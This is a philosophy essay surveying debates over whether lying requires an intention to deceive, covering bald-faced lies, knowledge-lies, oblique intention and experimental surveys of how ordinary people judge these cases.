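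Having a different motive doesn't by itself show that someone has no ordinary intention to deceive. An estate agent who says that a damp house is dry may care only about his commission, but he won't get it unless the buyer believes him. He therefore intends to deceive the buyer as a means to the commission. The commuter's case is different because he gains nothing from the stranger's belief.

Sneddon (2024) replies to Krstić in *Lying and oblique intention*, also in *Analysis*, arguing that Krstić is wrong about both the cases and the notion of oblique intention.

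There is reason to doubt that a foreseen result is always intended. Someone who drives to work knows that she is wearing out her tyres, but it would be odd to say that she intends to. Asking what would count as failure often helps to show what someone intends. The commuter hasn't failed if the stranger laughs at him. Carson's witness testified only to save his life, so he hasn't failed if every juror disbelieves him but the defendant's friends leave him alone.

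Defenders of oblique intention can point to criminal law, where the idea is familiar. Duff discusses it in a chapter on foresight and responsibility in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. Suppose a man blows up an aeroplane to claim the insurance on its cargo. He would be just as rich if the passengers all survived, but we blame him much as if he had aimed at their deaths. In the same way, a juror who believes the frightened witness is as badly misinformed as one who believes an ordinary liar.

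Deceptionists often want the clause because it explains what is wrong with lying, so it makes sense for them to include deceptions that a speaker knowingly brings about. This is a reason to judge the witness *as if* he intended to deceive the jurors, but it doesn't show that he did.

Rutschmann and Wiegmann (2017), in *No need for an intention to deceive*, included what psychologists call *indifferent lies* in their experiments. The teller of an indifferent lie doesn't really care whether the hearer believes it, so the commuter is telling one. Krstić replied that people who tell such lies deceive their hearers intentionally, and that the lies therefore don't refute the clause.

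Wiegmann and Rutschmann (2020), in *Intending to deceive versus deceiving intentionally in indifferent lies*, agree that these speakers deceive intentionally, but deny that they must therefore intend to deceive. They gave 268 participants a new story of this kind and asked whether the speaker was lying, whether she intended to deceive the hearer, and whether she deceived him intentionally. Most said that she deceived him intentionally, but most also denied that she intended to deceive him.

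These answers may be compatible if you can do something intentionally without intending to do it, but philosophers of action disagree about whether you can. A man who starts a loud motorcycle at five in the morning, knowing that he will wake his neighbours, can hardly claim that he woke them by accident, even if he didn't set out to wake them.

A single story can't settle what an intention is, and some participants may have taken "an intention to deceive" to mean the speaker's main purpose. Even so, the result makes it harder to claim that people ordinarily use the phrase to cover deception that the speaker only foresees. A deceptionist could rewrite the clause to require deceiving intentionally. She would then have to make an exception for lies that nobody believes, since they deceive no one, and she would no longer be defending the claim that every liar intends to deceive.

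In his later *Functional analysis of human deception*, Krstić argues that people engage in deception only if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, and that they need not intend to mislead anyone. This would allow for deception without even an oblique intention to mislead. But it creates a further difficulty because it may exclude the frightened witness. The function of his testimony seems to be to keep him alive, and misleading the jurors looks like a by-product. Unless Krstić can assign functions in a way that avoids this result, the witness obliquely intends to deceive the jurors but doesn't engage in deception when they believe him.

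### Jokes that some people will believe

Counting foreseen deception also creates a problem for the definition of lying. Suppose a newspaper columnist writes on April Fools' Day that the town council is going to tax umbrellas. She means it as a joke and expects most readers to enjoy it, but she knows from previous years that a few will believe it. She has made a statement she believes is false, and she foresees that it will deceive some of the people she is addressing. If foreseen deception satisfies the clause, she meets every condition of the traditional definition and has lied, which seems wrong.

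This is especially awkward because one of the clause's main purposes was to exclude jokes, acting and sarcasm. If foreseeing deception is enough to satisfy the clause, the columnist avoids lying only when she expects every reader to get the joke.

A deceptionist might answer that a speaker obliquely intends a result only if she is virtually certain that it will happen. But the columnist is virtually certain that somebody will believe her, whereas Carson's witness only allows that some people may believe him. This standard would therefore count the columnist as a liar but could exclude the witness. In his 2021 paper on tell-tale signs, Krstić suggests a looser standard when he asks whether the liar intends to cause epistemic harm or "expects that he might cause it". That would include the witness, but also nearly anyone who makes a joke in front of a large audience.

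Asking whether the speaker regrets the result doesn't help either, since the witness may feel as sorry for the jurors as the columnist might for the readers who ring the town hall.

The best answer is probably that the columnist isn't lying, because she hasn't asserted anything. On this view, foreseen deception is enough for lying only if the speaker also asserts something she believes is false. An honest speaker who expects people to misunderstand her therefore isn't lying either. A doctor may tell a nervous patient that his tumour is benign, knowing that he will hear only the word "tumour" and think he is dying. She hasn't lied to him, because she believes what she told him.

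However, the requirement of assertion, rather than the clause, now excludes the joke, as it does on non-deceptionist definitions. The clause excludes only people who assert what they believe is false without expecting to deceive anyone. It no longer excludes even Stella, the creationist teacher whom Lackey doesn't consider a liar, because Stella presumably expects her pupils to believe what she tells them about evolution. It still excludes people like the student and Artie, if they assert what they say, whose denials made philosophers doubt the clause.

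Krstić himself can avoid this problem. In the 2021 paper, he takes cases like Artie's to support the view that asserting what you believe is false is enough for lying. He can therefore use foresight to decide whether a lie is deceptive without using it to decide whether a statement is a lie.

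## Are bald-faced lies called lies only by courtesy?

A deceptionist who can't find anyone the cheating student intends to deceive may decide that he isn't lying. She doesn't need Grice's theory of assertion to say this, because she can agree that the student asserted something he believed was false. She can also agree that anyone on campus would call it a bald-faced lie, but deny that a bald-faced lie is strictly a lie. On this view, people call it a lie only by courtesy, as a child may call his mother's best friend "Auntie".

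The linguist Marta Dynel took this position in 2011. In a passage that Harris quotes, she wrote that the folk term "should not be mistakenly equated with the concept of a lie approached theoretically". People may go on calling open untruths bald-faced lies, but a theory of lying needn't count them as lies.

Stokke replies that the deceptionist is the one using the word in a special sense. We can say that the student lied without stretching the word "lie", but saying he didn't lie restricts the word to only some of the things people ordinarily call lies. Stokke also remarks that no sensible theory equates "bald-faced lie" with "lie", since many lies are deceptive. Harris agrees, but doubts that Dynel was accusing anyone of such an obvious mistake.

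### Is "bald-faced" like "decoy"?

A mallard duck is a duck and a decoy duck isn't, so we can't tell from the form of the phrase whether a bald-faced lie is a lie. One test is to leave out the adjective. If someone says there is a duck on the pond and it turns out to be a decoy, she will normally take back what she said. But if the dean's secretary says that the student lied to the dean, and then learns that the dean knew the truth all along, she probably won't take it back. She may even add "bald-faced" to make the accusation stronger.

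A test that Stokke and others use to distinguish lying from misleading gives a similar result. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* illustrates it with a doctor whose dying patient asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday, but knows that he has since been killed. If she says "He's fine", she lies. If she says "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" and a colleague accuses her of lying, she can consistently answer that she never claimed the son was fine now. The student can't answer this way, because he did claim that he hadn't cheated. He would have to say "I didn't lie, because the dean already knew", which doesn't sound like a serious defence.

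A deceptionist could object that the test is the wrong one, because it distinguishes two ways of trying to deceive people and the student is doing neither. This is fair, but she still has to explain why his defence sounds so odd. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska similarly ask deceptionists to explain why bald-faced lies seem to be lies at all.

### Can a theory choose its own concept of lying?

Harris doesn't dispute that we would ordinarily say the student lied, but he doubts that this should count for much. He thinks philosophers have had very little success in analysing ordinary concepts by testing definitions against intuitions. The ordinary concept of lying might be inconsistent or overlook a distinction that matters. He would rather begin by asking what a theory needs a concept of lying for.

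He suggests that biologists may need the concept of lying to describe what some of our mental capacities are for, if lying played a part in the evolution of the human mind, and that moral philosophers may need it to say which acts are permissible. These theories may not need the same concept, and either might do better with one that excludes bald-faced lies. For example, a consequentialist who cares about misinformation might want to distinguish deceptive lies from bald-faced lies, because a successful deceptive lie leaves somebody misinformed and a successful bald-faced lie doesn't. A Kantian who thinks that lying is wrong because of the intention to deceive might also want to distinguish them.

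Most philosophers of lying reject this approach. Viebahn describes a broad consensus, from which Dynel and Harris dissent, that a definition should respect the judgements of ordinary speakers where possible. Carson argued in 2006 that anyone who wants to revise the concept of lying has to give a reason, because people use it in everyday life and face moral questions about it there. Arico and Fallis contrast lying with aluminium, which it would be silly to investigate by asking people for their intuitions. They argue that lying is part of social life, and that a moral philosopher who asks whether it is always wrong is presumably asking about lying as people normally understand it.

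Harris is right that a theory can define its terms as it likes. Botanists have good reasons to count bananas as berries and exclude strawberries, but that doesn't make a greengrocer wrong to label strawberries "Berries". Similarly, a deceptionist can define lying so that it requires an intention to deceive, and the definition may be useful. Carson and Sorensen could agree that everyone who lies *in that sense* intends to deceive. The definition doesn't contradict their claim, which is about lying in the ordinary sense.

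I also doubt that the traditional definition would best serve moral theory. A consequentialist who worries about misinformation should worry as much about Mary as about a liar, since she misled John by truthfully telling him that Valentino had mononucleosis. He seems to need the concept of a deceptive statement, whether true or false. Harris himself mentions that ethics may need only a broad concept of dishonesty, and that lying may not be an interesting category. But someone who wants to know when we can hold people to their word has good reason to count the student as a liar. Arico and Fallis point out that bald-faced lies resemble insincere promises and break the social norm against saying what you believe is false. So even if the right concept depends on the theory, some theories may need one that doesn't require an intent to deceive.

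### Do people say that the speaker lied?

Surveys can test the claim, made by some deceptionists, that bald-faced lies aren't lies in the *ordinary* sense. The earliest relevant survey, which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published in 1981, predates the philosophical dispute. They asked people to read short stories and rate a character's statement from 1 ("very sure non-lie") to 7 ("very sure lie"). According to Arico and Fallis, a false statement scored 6.96 when the speaker believed it was false and meant to deceive. Statements made without the intention to deceive scored 4.70, and statements that the speaker didn't believe were false scored 3.48.

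These figures are moderately encouraging for Dynel. A score of 4.70 is on the "lie" side of the scale, but much closer to the midpoint than to 7. We can't tell from an average whether most people were unsure or some were confident that the speaker lied and others were confident that he didn't.

In 2003, Marjorie Taylor and two colleagues asked children aged four to seven whether characters in stories were lying or pretending. For some stories, they took a lie and changed the situation so that everyone in it knew the character wasn't telling the truth. The researchers expected these to count as pretending, but the children often said the character was lying, and so did adults. Both groups could tell pretending from lying when the stories included typical features of pretending, such as taking on a role for fun.

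Arico and Fallis (2013) designed their experiment to test the philosophers' definitions. They recruited 216 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course who hadn't discussed lying in class. They wrote six stories, each in four versions, in which the main character told the truth, told an ordinary lie, told a bald-faced lie, or said something false and added a disclaimer. Each student read all four versions, each from a different story. Arico and Fallis left out 22 students who failed to recognise an ordinary lie or who called a plainly true statement a lie.

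In one of the bald-faced versions, Peter was supposed to clean out his Aunt Jane's attic on Friday but went to a baseball game instead. He told her he had to stay at home to help Susan with her homework. Aunt Jane holds up his ticket stub from the game and asks Susan whether he stayed at home. Susan can see the stub but says that he did.

After each story, the students answered a question such as "Did Charlie lie about gambling?" on a scale from 1 ("Definitely did not lie") to 7 ("Definitely lied"). Bald-faced lies averaged 6.88 and ordinary lies 6.89. Nearly 94% of the students gave the bald-faced lie a 7. The false statements with disclaimers scored 6.34, although one of the speakers admitted that she wouldn't tell the truth if she had done what her boyfriend suspected.

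This seems to refute the comparison with decoy ducks, at least as an account of how people talk. The question was whether the person had lied, and it didn't use the phrase "bald-faced lie". If we asked people whether a decoy duck was a duck, we wouldn't expect nearly all of them to choose the top of the scale.

Arico and Fallis's survey doesn't refute the traditional definition, because they didn't ask whether the speakers intended to deceive anyone. Susan, for example, might hope her aunt will think somebody else used Peter's ticket. Arico and Fallis find this objection unconvincing. They would expect a sizeable minority of students to see no attempt to deceive, because the characters were facing people who knew the truth or had solid evidence of it. If those students accepted the traditional definition, they would have denied that the speaker lied. But more than 98% scored the bald-faced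 lies at 5 or above, and Arico and Fallis think it highly unlikely that nearly all of them saw an attempt to deceive.

### Do people think that the speaker intends to deceive?

Later experiments made that possibility seem more plausible. In *Understanding Bald-Faced Lies*, Meibauer (2016) used a questionnaire to ask people whether eight supposed bald-faced lies were lies and whether they were deceptive. People generally judged them to be both. Rutschmann and Wiegmann ran two experiments the following year, and Viebahn reports that their participants also judged the bald-faced lies to be lies and thought the speakers intended to deceive.

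These results give deceptionists an explanation that the courtesy reply lacked. Perhaps people use "lie" as the traditional definition says they should, but wrongly think that the student is trying to fool the dean. That mistake wouldn't be surprising, since most people who deny something in real life have at least a faint hope that somebody will believe them, and readers may assume the same about the student even if the story implies otherwise.

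But it isn't clear that Meibauer's participants were attributing an intention to deceive. He asked his question in German and translated it as whether the speaker "acted deceptively". Krstić and Wiegmann note in *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow* (2022) that the German is closer to "Did the speaker intentionally deceive?" This matters because Wiegmann and Rutschmann found that people may say that a speaker deceived her hearer intentionally but didn't intend to deceive him.

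Deceiving requires success, so a participant who answers yes, the speaker deceived, is literally saying that he fooled somebody with a statement that everyone knew was false. She more likely means that he behaved dishonestly, which nobody denies. If so, her answer supports deceptionists much less.

Rutschmann and Wiegmann also tested indifferent lies, which avoid one problem with the student's case because the hearer doesn't already know the truth. But a deceptionist can still say that an indifferent speaker obliquely intends to deceive. To test the intent-to-deceive clause properly, researchers needed a speaker who neither wants nor expects to deceive.

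### Blushes and growing noses

Krstić and Wiegmann used tell-tale sign lies in two experiments. They predicted that people would say the speakers lied without intending to deceive, and most participants said this. In Pinocchio's case, Viebahn reports that a clear majority judged that he was lying to the police, and a clear majority judged that he didn't intend to deceive them.

This is the best experimental evidence against the clause. The deceptionist can't say that these people misread the story, as readers may misread the student's, because they said themselves that Pinocchio did not intend to deceive the police. If they were applying the traditional definition, they should also have said that he wasn't lying to the police.

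The story may have influenced their answers, however. In Viebahn's version, Pinocchio's nose starts to grow as soon as he "forms the intention to lie". A reader who sees that Pinocchio expects his nose to grow has in effect learned from the narrator that he will lie. Stories about people who blush when they lie have the same problem. It would be useful to ask people about a nose that grows whenever its owner says something he believes is false, since this description doesn't use the word "lie".

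The result has some value despite the wording. Readers would notice something wrong with a story about a bachelor whose wife was waiting for him at home. If people thought that every liar intends to deceive, the story of a man who forms an intention to lie so that the police will learn the truth should seem similarly confused. Most participants apparently followed it easily enough. But people accept a lot of strange things in stories, especially stories about Pinocchio, so this is only modest evidence about what "lie" means.

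Some participants may also have thought that Pinocchio intended to deceive Tony, if not the police. The version of Artie's story in which Tony is elsewhere would be a better test of whether people think every liar intends to deceive *someone*.

### Do people call any insincere statement a lie?

Perhaps the participants in these experiments noticed that the speaker didn't believe what he said and answered "lie" without considering anything else. Arico and Fallis acknowledge that their results would look the same if people called any statement a lie if the speaker believed it was false. They doubt that people do this, because actors and sarcastic speakers don't count as liars. They also cite a 1995 study by Kate Sullivan and colleagues, which found that older children distinguish lies from jokes.

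Their own second experiment is slightly awkward for them, though. In it, 209 of the same students read about a senator giving a series of satellite interviews while running for president. He says on air that his opponent wants to invade Spain to fight terrorism, which he knows is untrue. In some versions he thinks he is on a real news programme, and in others he thinks he is in a comedy sketch on *Saturday Night Live*. When he believed he was on the news, the average scores were 6.55 if he was right and 6.43 if he was wrong. When he believed he was on the comedy show, they were 4.50 if he was right and 5.19 if he was wrong.

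A man who says something false in a comedy sketch, and knows that it is a sketch, isn't lying. Yet the students' average score was on the "lie" side of "Not sure". Arico and Fallis suggest that the students may have assumed that politicians always lie, or that the line may not have been funny enough for them to recognise it as a joke. Either is possible. A score a little above the midpoint, like this one or Coleman and Kay's 4.70, doesn't show much. The bald-faced lies scored more than two points higher than the sketch, although the speakers disbelieved their words in both, so disbelief alone doesn't explain the students' answers.

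In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) tested this more directly by changing the speaker's motive while keeping his false statement the same. In one of their stories, John teaches physics to primary school children at a summer camp. He explains the Bohr model, in which electrons circle the nucleus, though he knows it is false. He chooses it in the well-meaning version because a more accurate model would only confuse his pupils, and in the deceptive version because he wants to deceive them about the real structure of the atom.

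Their first two experiments each recruited 120 people from Britain and the United States. Half read well-meaning versions of two stories and half read deceptive versions. They said how far they agreed with the statement that the teacher "is lying", on a six-point scale without a neutral option. In all four stories, Gaszczyk and Krogulska found that more people agreed with it when the teacher wanted to mislead his pupils:

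| What the teacher explains | "Is lying", well-meaning version | "Is lying", deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the atom | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| Evolution | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Solar system | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Laws of motion | 36.7% | 78.0% |

In a third experiment with 179 people, they added a neutral answer and a version that didn't mention the teacher's motive. People rated whether he was lying on a seven-point scale, with lower numbers meaning stronger agreement. The average was 2.88 for the deceptive teacher, 4.08 for the well-meaning one and 4.29 when the story gave no motive. People seem to assume that a teacher means well unless they learn otherwise.

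These results make it unlikely that people say "lie" simply because the speaker disbelieves his words. In the first experiment, about a third of the participants in the well-meaning condition did not agree that the teacher knew his explanation was false, but the main results were similar when anyone who gave this answer was excluded. The results also lend some support to Lackey's judgement about Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, since many people evidently don't think that a teacher lies whenever she tells a class something she believes is false. However, Stella rejects what she teaches altogether, while John thinks his false model will help the children understand atoms.

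### Does a bad motive make the difference?

Gaszczyk and Krogulska conclude that non-deceptionists are right to define lying as insincere assertion, but need a further condition in at least some cases. An intention to deceive is an obvious candidate, though they point out that not every version of this condition would help. John wants his pupils to believe the Bohr model whether his motive is good or bad, so if lying requires only that he disbelieves what he says and wants his audience to believe it, he lies in both cases. Lackey's definition does better, because only the deceptive John is trying to conceal anything. But it has trouble with the cheating student, whom most people would also call a liar.

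The two versions of the story also differ in more than John's intention. The deceptive John knows that a better explanation would mean much more work for him, so he looks lazy as well as deceitful. The story also uses the word "deceive" to describe his motive, which may make it seem more natural to say that he is lying.

Non-deceptionists could try to explain the difference without the clause. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest treating the well-meaning explanation as loose talk. Someone who says that a train leaves at three when it leaves at one minute past isn't usually lying, because what she says is accurate enough for the purpose. Perhaps the same is true of John when he wants to give children a rough idea of the atom. But the deceptive John gives the same children exactly the same explanation, so it should be equally accurate for their purposes. A defender of this view would have to say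 that John's purpose matters too, which brings his intentions back into the account.

They also mention Andrew Peet's definition, on which liars show poor "testimonial worth" in their insincere assertions. Roughly, they reveal bad character as informants. This is true of the deceptive John but not the well-meaning one. It is presumably true of the cheating student too, so Peet can count him as a liar without having to identify a victim. Pinocchio is a harder case, since he is trying to help the police find a murderer and it isn't obvious what is wrong with his character as an informant.

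An experiment on conversational hints also suggests that people consider a speaker's intentions when deciding whether she lied. Viebahn describes a 2019 study by Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi, whose participants read fifteen stories in which someone hinted at something she believed was false. They considered her a liar in only two. Wiegmann later repeated the study and added a statement that the speaker wanted her hearer to believe the false hint. All the scores rose, and nine of the fifteen were clearly above the midpoint. The original stories may have left some readers unsure whether the speaker meant to hint at anything, in which case the added statement told them what she was communicating as well as why.

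Together, the experiments fit quite well with a suggestion that Arico and Fallis mention but don't adopt, that lying is a *prototype concept*. People apply such a concept by comparing a case with typical examples, not by checking it against a list of requirements. Robins, for example, are more typical birds than penguins. An intention to deceive could similarly be typical of lies without being required, so that mentioning it makes people more willing to call a doubtful statement a lie. This would explain why the clause requiring that intention seemed so obviously right for so long. But it wouldn't support the courtesy reply, because an atypical lie would still be a lie, just as a penguin is still a bird.

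### Why might people be wrong?

A deceptionist could still say that most people are mistaken about the student and Pinocchio. Perhaps they call the student a liar because they disapprove of him. John and Angelo Turri raised a similar worry about stories in which a man tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth. According to Viebahn, when participants were asked a simple question, more than 80% said that the man had lied. Turri and Turri suspected that some people only wanted to blame him, so they let participants choose between two answers: he tried to lie and did, or he tried to lie but "only thinks he lied". This time, 90% chose the second answer.

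Wiegmann and two colleagues thought that the new answers had confused people, who may have chosen the second one to show that they had noticed the statement was true. They added to both answers that his statement had turned out to be true, and a clear majority then said that he had lied. We should therefore be cautious about any experiment that uses only one wording of the question, including those on bald-faced lies. A good test of the courtesy reply might let people say that a statement was dishonest, or that others would call it a lie, without having to say that the speaker lied.

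Blame may well affect some answers about the student, who is trying to avoid a punishment he deserves, but it doesn't explain the answers about Pinocchio nearly as well. He is frightened of a murderer and is doing his best to help the police, yet most people said he was lying.

Non-deceptionists sometimes set ordinary judgements aside too. The students in Arico and Fallis's experiment rated bald-faced lies about as wrong as ordinary lies. Sorensen agrees that they are lies but calls the strength of our disapproval a "rhetorical illusion". In his view, the cheating student's offence is evading a just punishment. So it isn't enough to object that most people disagree with Dynel, because most people also disagree with Sorensen about how wrong bald-faced lies are. But Sorensen offers an explanation of what they are reacting to. Dynel could use it to say that people call the student a liar because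 they see him getting away with something, but she would need another explanation for Pinocchio.

She would also have to give up the appeal to dictionaries, which deceptionists often use to support the clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of lying as making "a false statement with the intention to deceive". Dictionaries are supposed to describe how people use words, so if a theory of lying needn't follow ordinary usage, it needn't follow the dictionary either. And if ordinary usage does matter, what people say about particular cases is better evidence of it than a one-line definition, which the lexicographer probably wrote with ordinary lies in mind.

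## Do knowledge-lies deceive after all?

The idea that bald-faced lies are lies in name only does not explain knowledge-lies. The pupils who falsely confess to breaking a window are keeping the truth from a teacher who wants to know it, and most people would readily call their confessions lies. Deceptionists therefore have to argue that these speakers intend to deceive. They have a better chance here than with the cheating student, because a knowledge-liar wants to affect what his hearer thinks.

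### Spartacus and Dr Heart

Sorensen's best-known example, from 2010, comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Spartacus*. The Roman general Crassus has put down a slave revolt and offers to spare his captives from crucifixion if they identify their leader. Before Spartacus can give himself up, another slave stands and claims to be him. Others do the same, until the whole hillside is shouting "I'm Spartacus!" A slave who joins in late can't hope that Crassus will believe him, but he wants to keep Crassus from knowing which of them is Spartacus.

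The slave who speaks first may be telling an ordinary lie. If nobody had joined in, Crassus would probably have believed him, and he may have been offering to die in his leader's place. The slaves who follow him are better examples of what Sorensen has in mind.

In a 2011 reply to Sorensen, the philosopher Julia Staffel discusses a less dramatic case. Dr Head is thinking of firing Dr Appendix for his weak research, but doesn't want to do so unless he *knows* that the research is weak. He asks Dr Heart, aware that Heart would praise the research if it were good but might not admit it if it were bad. The research is bad, but Heart says it is good. Head may still suspect that Appendix's work is poor, but he can no longer claim to know it.

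Heart doesn't need to change Head's mind. According to the handbook chapter *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies*, the hearer of a knowledge-lie may even keep believing the truth. Sorensen concludes that a knowledge-liar doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and that this makes his lie less bad than an ordinary one.

### Making someone less sure of the truth

Staffel argues that standard knowledge-lies, including almost all of Sorensen's own, involve deception. They make the hearer more confident in something false, and she thinks this is enough to deceive him even if he never comes to believe it. Fallis agrees, as does Krauss (2017) in *Lying, risk and accuracy*.

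Suppose the manager of a ferry company has to find out whether a deckhand locked a safety gate. He didn't. At first she has no idea, so her credence that he locked it is 0.5. Then the ship's engineer honestly tells her that he saw the gate standing open after the deckhand left, and her credence falls to 0.1. Finally the cook, a friend of the deckhand, says that he watched him lock it.

The manager thinks the cook would certainly say this if it were true, and that there is a one in three chance he would say it if it were false. So his statement is three times as likely if the deckhand locked the gate as if he didn't. According to Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence given new evidence, she should multiply the odds by three. A credence of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a credence of 0.25.

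The manager still correctly thinks that the deckhand left the gate open, but her confidence has dropped from 90% to 75%. If the cook wanted to stop her from knowing what happened, without expecting her to believe him, he told a knowledge-lie. On Staffel's view, he still deceived her.

Dr Heart's lie works similarly. Heart would certainly praise good research but might not praise bad research, so his praise is some evidence that the research is good, and Head would be unreasonable to ignore it. His praise would be worthless as evidence only if he were certain to praise the research either way, and then Head would have had nothing to learn by asking him.

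If Staffel is right, Sorensen can't say that knowledge-lies are less bad because they don't deceive, but they could still be less bad because they deceive less. Krauss thinks that a liar is more blameworthy the more *expected epistemic damage* he does, which is how much less accurate he expects his hearer's credence to become if she trusts him. Krauss doesn't choose between the several ways of measuring accuracy. A common one measures inaccuracy as the square of the distance between the credence and the truth. By that measure, the cook raises the manager's inaccuracy from 0.01 to 0.0625. If he had raised her credence to 0.9, her inaccuracy would have been 0.81, and he would have done about fifteen times as much damage.

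But a small change in credence can have the same practical results as a large one. If the manager keeps a careless deckhand because she isn't quite sure enough to sack him, her passengers are in as much danger as if she thought he was innocent. So a knowledge-liar may do as much harm as an ordinary liar, even if he does much less epistemic damage.

### Does the lie work by taking away knowledge?

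Sorensen also connects his examples to the *knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, a principle held by some philosophers that we should act on a claim only if we know it. If people follow this norm, a liar should be able to change what they do by depriving them of knowledge, and Heart seems to do this to Head.

In *What liars can tell us about the knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, Fallis denies that the examples support the norm. He uses a Bayesian framework to argue that in each of them the lie changes people's behaviour by changing their beliefs. In the ferry example, suppose the manager thinks that sacking an innocent deckhand would be four times as bad as keeping a careless one. She should then sack him only if her credence that he locked the gate is below 0.2. If the cook's lie raises her credence from 0.1 to 0.25, it saves his friend's job, and we can explain how without mentioning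 what the manager knows.

The same explanation applies to a story in *Lying, more or less*, by Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer. A television weatherman wants the golf course to himself. He knows there is only a 30% chance of rain the next day, but he forecasts rain. His viewers don't have to believe him for this to work. Someone who would play golf if the chance of rain were below 40% will stay at home if the forecast makes him think it is 50%.

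Fallis accepts that we can imagine lies that target a person's knowledge but not her beliefs, but he argues that they can't affect what she does. Suppose a stubborn gardener knows from a book that some mushrooms are poisonous, and a neighbour tells him, falsely, that the book is full of mistakes. The gardener now has a reason to doubt what he read, and many epistemologists would say that he no longer knows it. But if he remains as sure as ever, he will still throw the mushrooms away.

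One might object that Head has resolved not to fire anyone unless he *knows* that the person's research is weak. Perhaps Heart's statement leaves him just as confident but makes him realise that he can't claim to know. He would then keep Appendix because he correctly believes that he lacks knowledge. If so, Heart has changed Head's behaviour without making him more confident in any falsehood. But it is hard to fill in the details, because Head would have to give Heart's opinion enough weight to destroy his knowledge but not enough to affect his confidence.

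The objection is easier to state if the ferry company has a formal rule that managers can't sack anyone when two witnesses disagree. The cook can then save his friend even if the manager gives his word no weight. But then he doesn't need to affect what she knows either. He only has to go on record, which puts him in much the same position as the cheating student. Fallis therefore seems to be right about the cases that concern Sorensen, in which the liar gets his way by leaving someone unsure.

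### Staffel's exceptions

Staffel allows that some knowledge-lies don't deceive, but she regards them as deviant. In some of these cases, the assertion that keeps the hearer from knowing only happens to be a lie. For example, a woman is at a station, and her train has moved from platform 4 to platform 9. Her brother wants her to miss the announcement, so he talks loudly over it, telling her that her train leaves from platform 4. He knows she never listens to him. Any other loud remark, including a true one, would have worked as well.

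In other cases, the lie only incidentally fails to deceive. Suppose a walker's credence that a certain bridge is open is 0.3. The bridge is closed, and her guide, who knows that a ranger is about to tell her so, first tells her that it is open. If she gives the guide and the ranger equal weight, their statements cancel out and her credence returns to 0.3. The guide has pushed her towards a falsehood, just as an ordinary liar would, and her credence ends up no higher only because the ranger happens to push her the other way.

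A deceptionist has to account for such unusual cases because she claims that every liar intends to deceive. Setting them aside would be reasonable if the question were whether knowledge-lies *usually* deceive. She might say that the brother asserted nothing, because he was only using his voice to make a noise. This would be convincing if he had recited the alphabet, but it is less convincing if he looks at his sister and tells her which platform to go to.

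The deceptionist can also reply that the guide intends the walker to be more confident that the bridge is open than she would have been if only the ranger had spoken to her. But this means comparing her confidence with what it would otherwise have been, not with what it was before. The difference between these comparisons also matters for Spartacus.

Imagine that there are only ten captives. Suppose Crassus thinks that every man who claims to be Spartacus is equally likely to be him, and rules out the others once somebody has made the claim. Suppose also that the real Spartacus manages to confess first, as he doesn't in the film. Crassus's credences then change as follows:

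| Who has claimed to be Spartacus | Credence in the real Spartacus | Credence in the second man to speak | Credence in the tenth man to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spartacus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spartacus and one other man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tenth man raises Crassus's credence in his own false claim from 0 to 0.1, so by Staffel's standard the man deceives Crassus. He also makes Crassus slightly less confident in the eight other false claims. After all the men have spoken, Crassus's credences are the same as before anyone spoke. If the slaves have deceived him, it is because he would have known the truth if only Spartacus had confessed.

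In the film, the others speak before Spartacus can, so Crassus never has the knowledge that their lies are supposed to take away. The lies keep him ignorant, but he knows no less than he did before.

### A room full of liars

Krstić agrees with Sorensen that knowledge-lies are not intended to deceive. In *Knowledge-lies re-examined*, published online in 2017, he argues that they work by destroying the hearer's trust in *everyone's* testimony on the matter. A person in a room full of obvious liars will trust nobody there, so she can no longer know something she knew only because an honest person told her.

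Krstić argues from this account as follows:

1. A knowledge-liar who asserts *p* does not intend to give his hearer evidence about whether *p* is true.
2. So he does not intend to make her more confident in *p*.
3. So he does not intend to deceive her.

Krstić claims that a knowledge-liar doesn't intend to deceive people by raising their confidence in a falsehood. He doesn't deny here that we can deceive people this way, and in his later paper on tell-tale signs he includes it among the standard ways of deceiving.

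We can adapt the ferry example to fit his account. Suppose the cook tells the manager that he watched the deckhand lock the gate, although everyone knows he was ashore that night. Three more of the crew tell her equally ridiculous stories. She decides that the crew are playing games with her and ignores everything they have told her, including the engineer's claim. Since the engineer's word was her only reason for thinking the gate was open, her credence that it was locked returns to 0.5.

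Nobody has given her any evidence that the gate was locked. In the original example, the cook's statement was what epistemologists call a *rebutting defeater*, evidence against the engineer's conclusion. The ridiculous stories are an *undercutting defeater*, which counts only against relying on the engineer to find out what happened.

But the manager's credence in the falsehood has still risen, from 0.1 to 0.5. This is a larger rise than when she took the cook's statement as evidence, and on the squared measure of accuracy her loss is more than four times as great. Krstić's second step therefore doesn't follow from his first. If the crew know that she will become more confident that the gate was locked once she stops trusting the engineer, they can intend this result without offering any evidence that it was locked.

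Krstić could answer that the manager has only lost a reason. Nobody had deceived her when her credence started at 0.5, so it would be odd to call her deceived because it is 0.5 again. A deceptionist might compare the crew to a thief who takes a woman's wages on the day she earns them. She is as rich as she was the day before, but he has still stolen from her. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the crew have made the manager worse off, but it doesn't settle whether they did so by deceiving her.

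People can take away someone's reason for believing a truth without deceiving that person. Suppose a barrister thinks her client is guilty. She truthfully points out to the jury that the eyewitness wasn't wearing his glasses. She wants the jurors to be less sure that her client is guilty, and so more confident that her client is innocent, which she thinks is false. Yet she has told them a fact they ought to take into account, and most of us would hesitate to say that she was deceiving them.

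The crew aren't much like the barrister, because the engineer is perfectly reliable and they want the manager to think otherwise. If she comes to believe that he was joining in their game, they have deceived her about him, whatever happens to her credence about the gate. On Newey's broad definition, under which the intended false belief can be about anything, this would be enough to make them liars.

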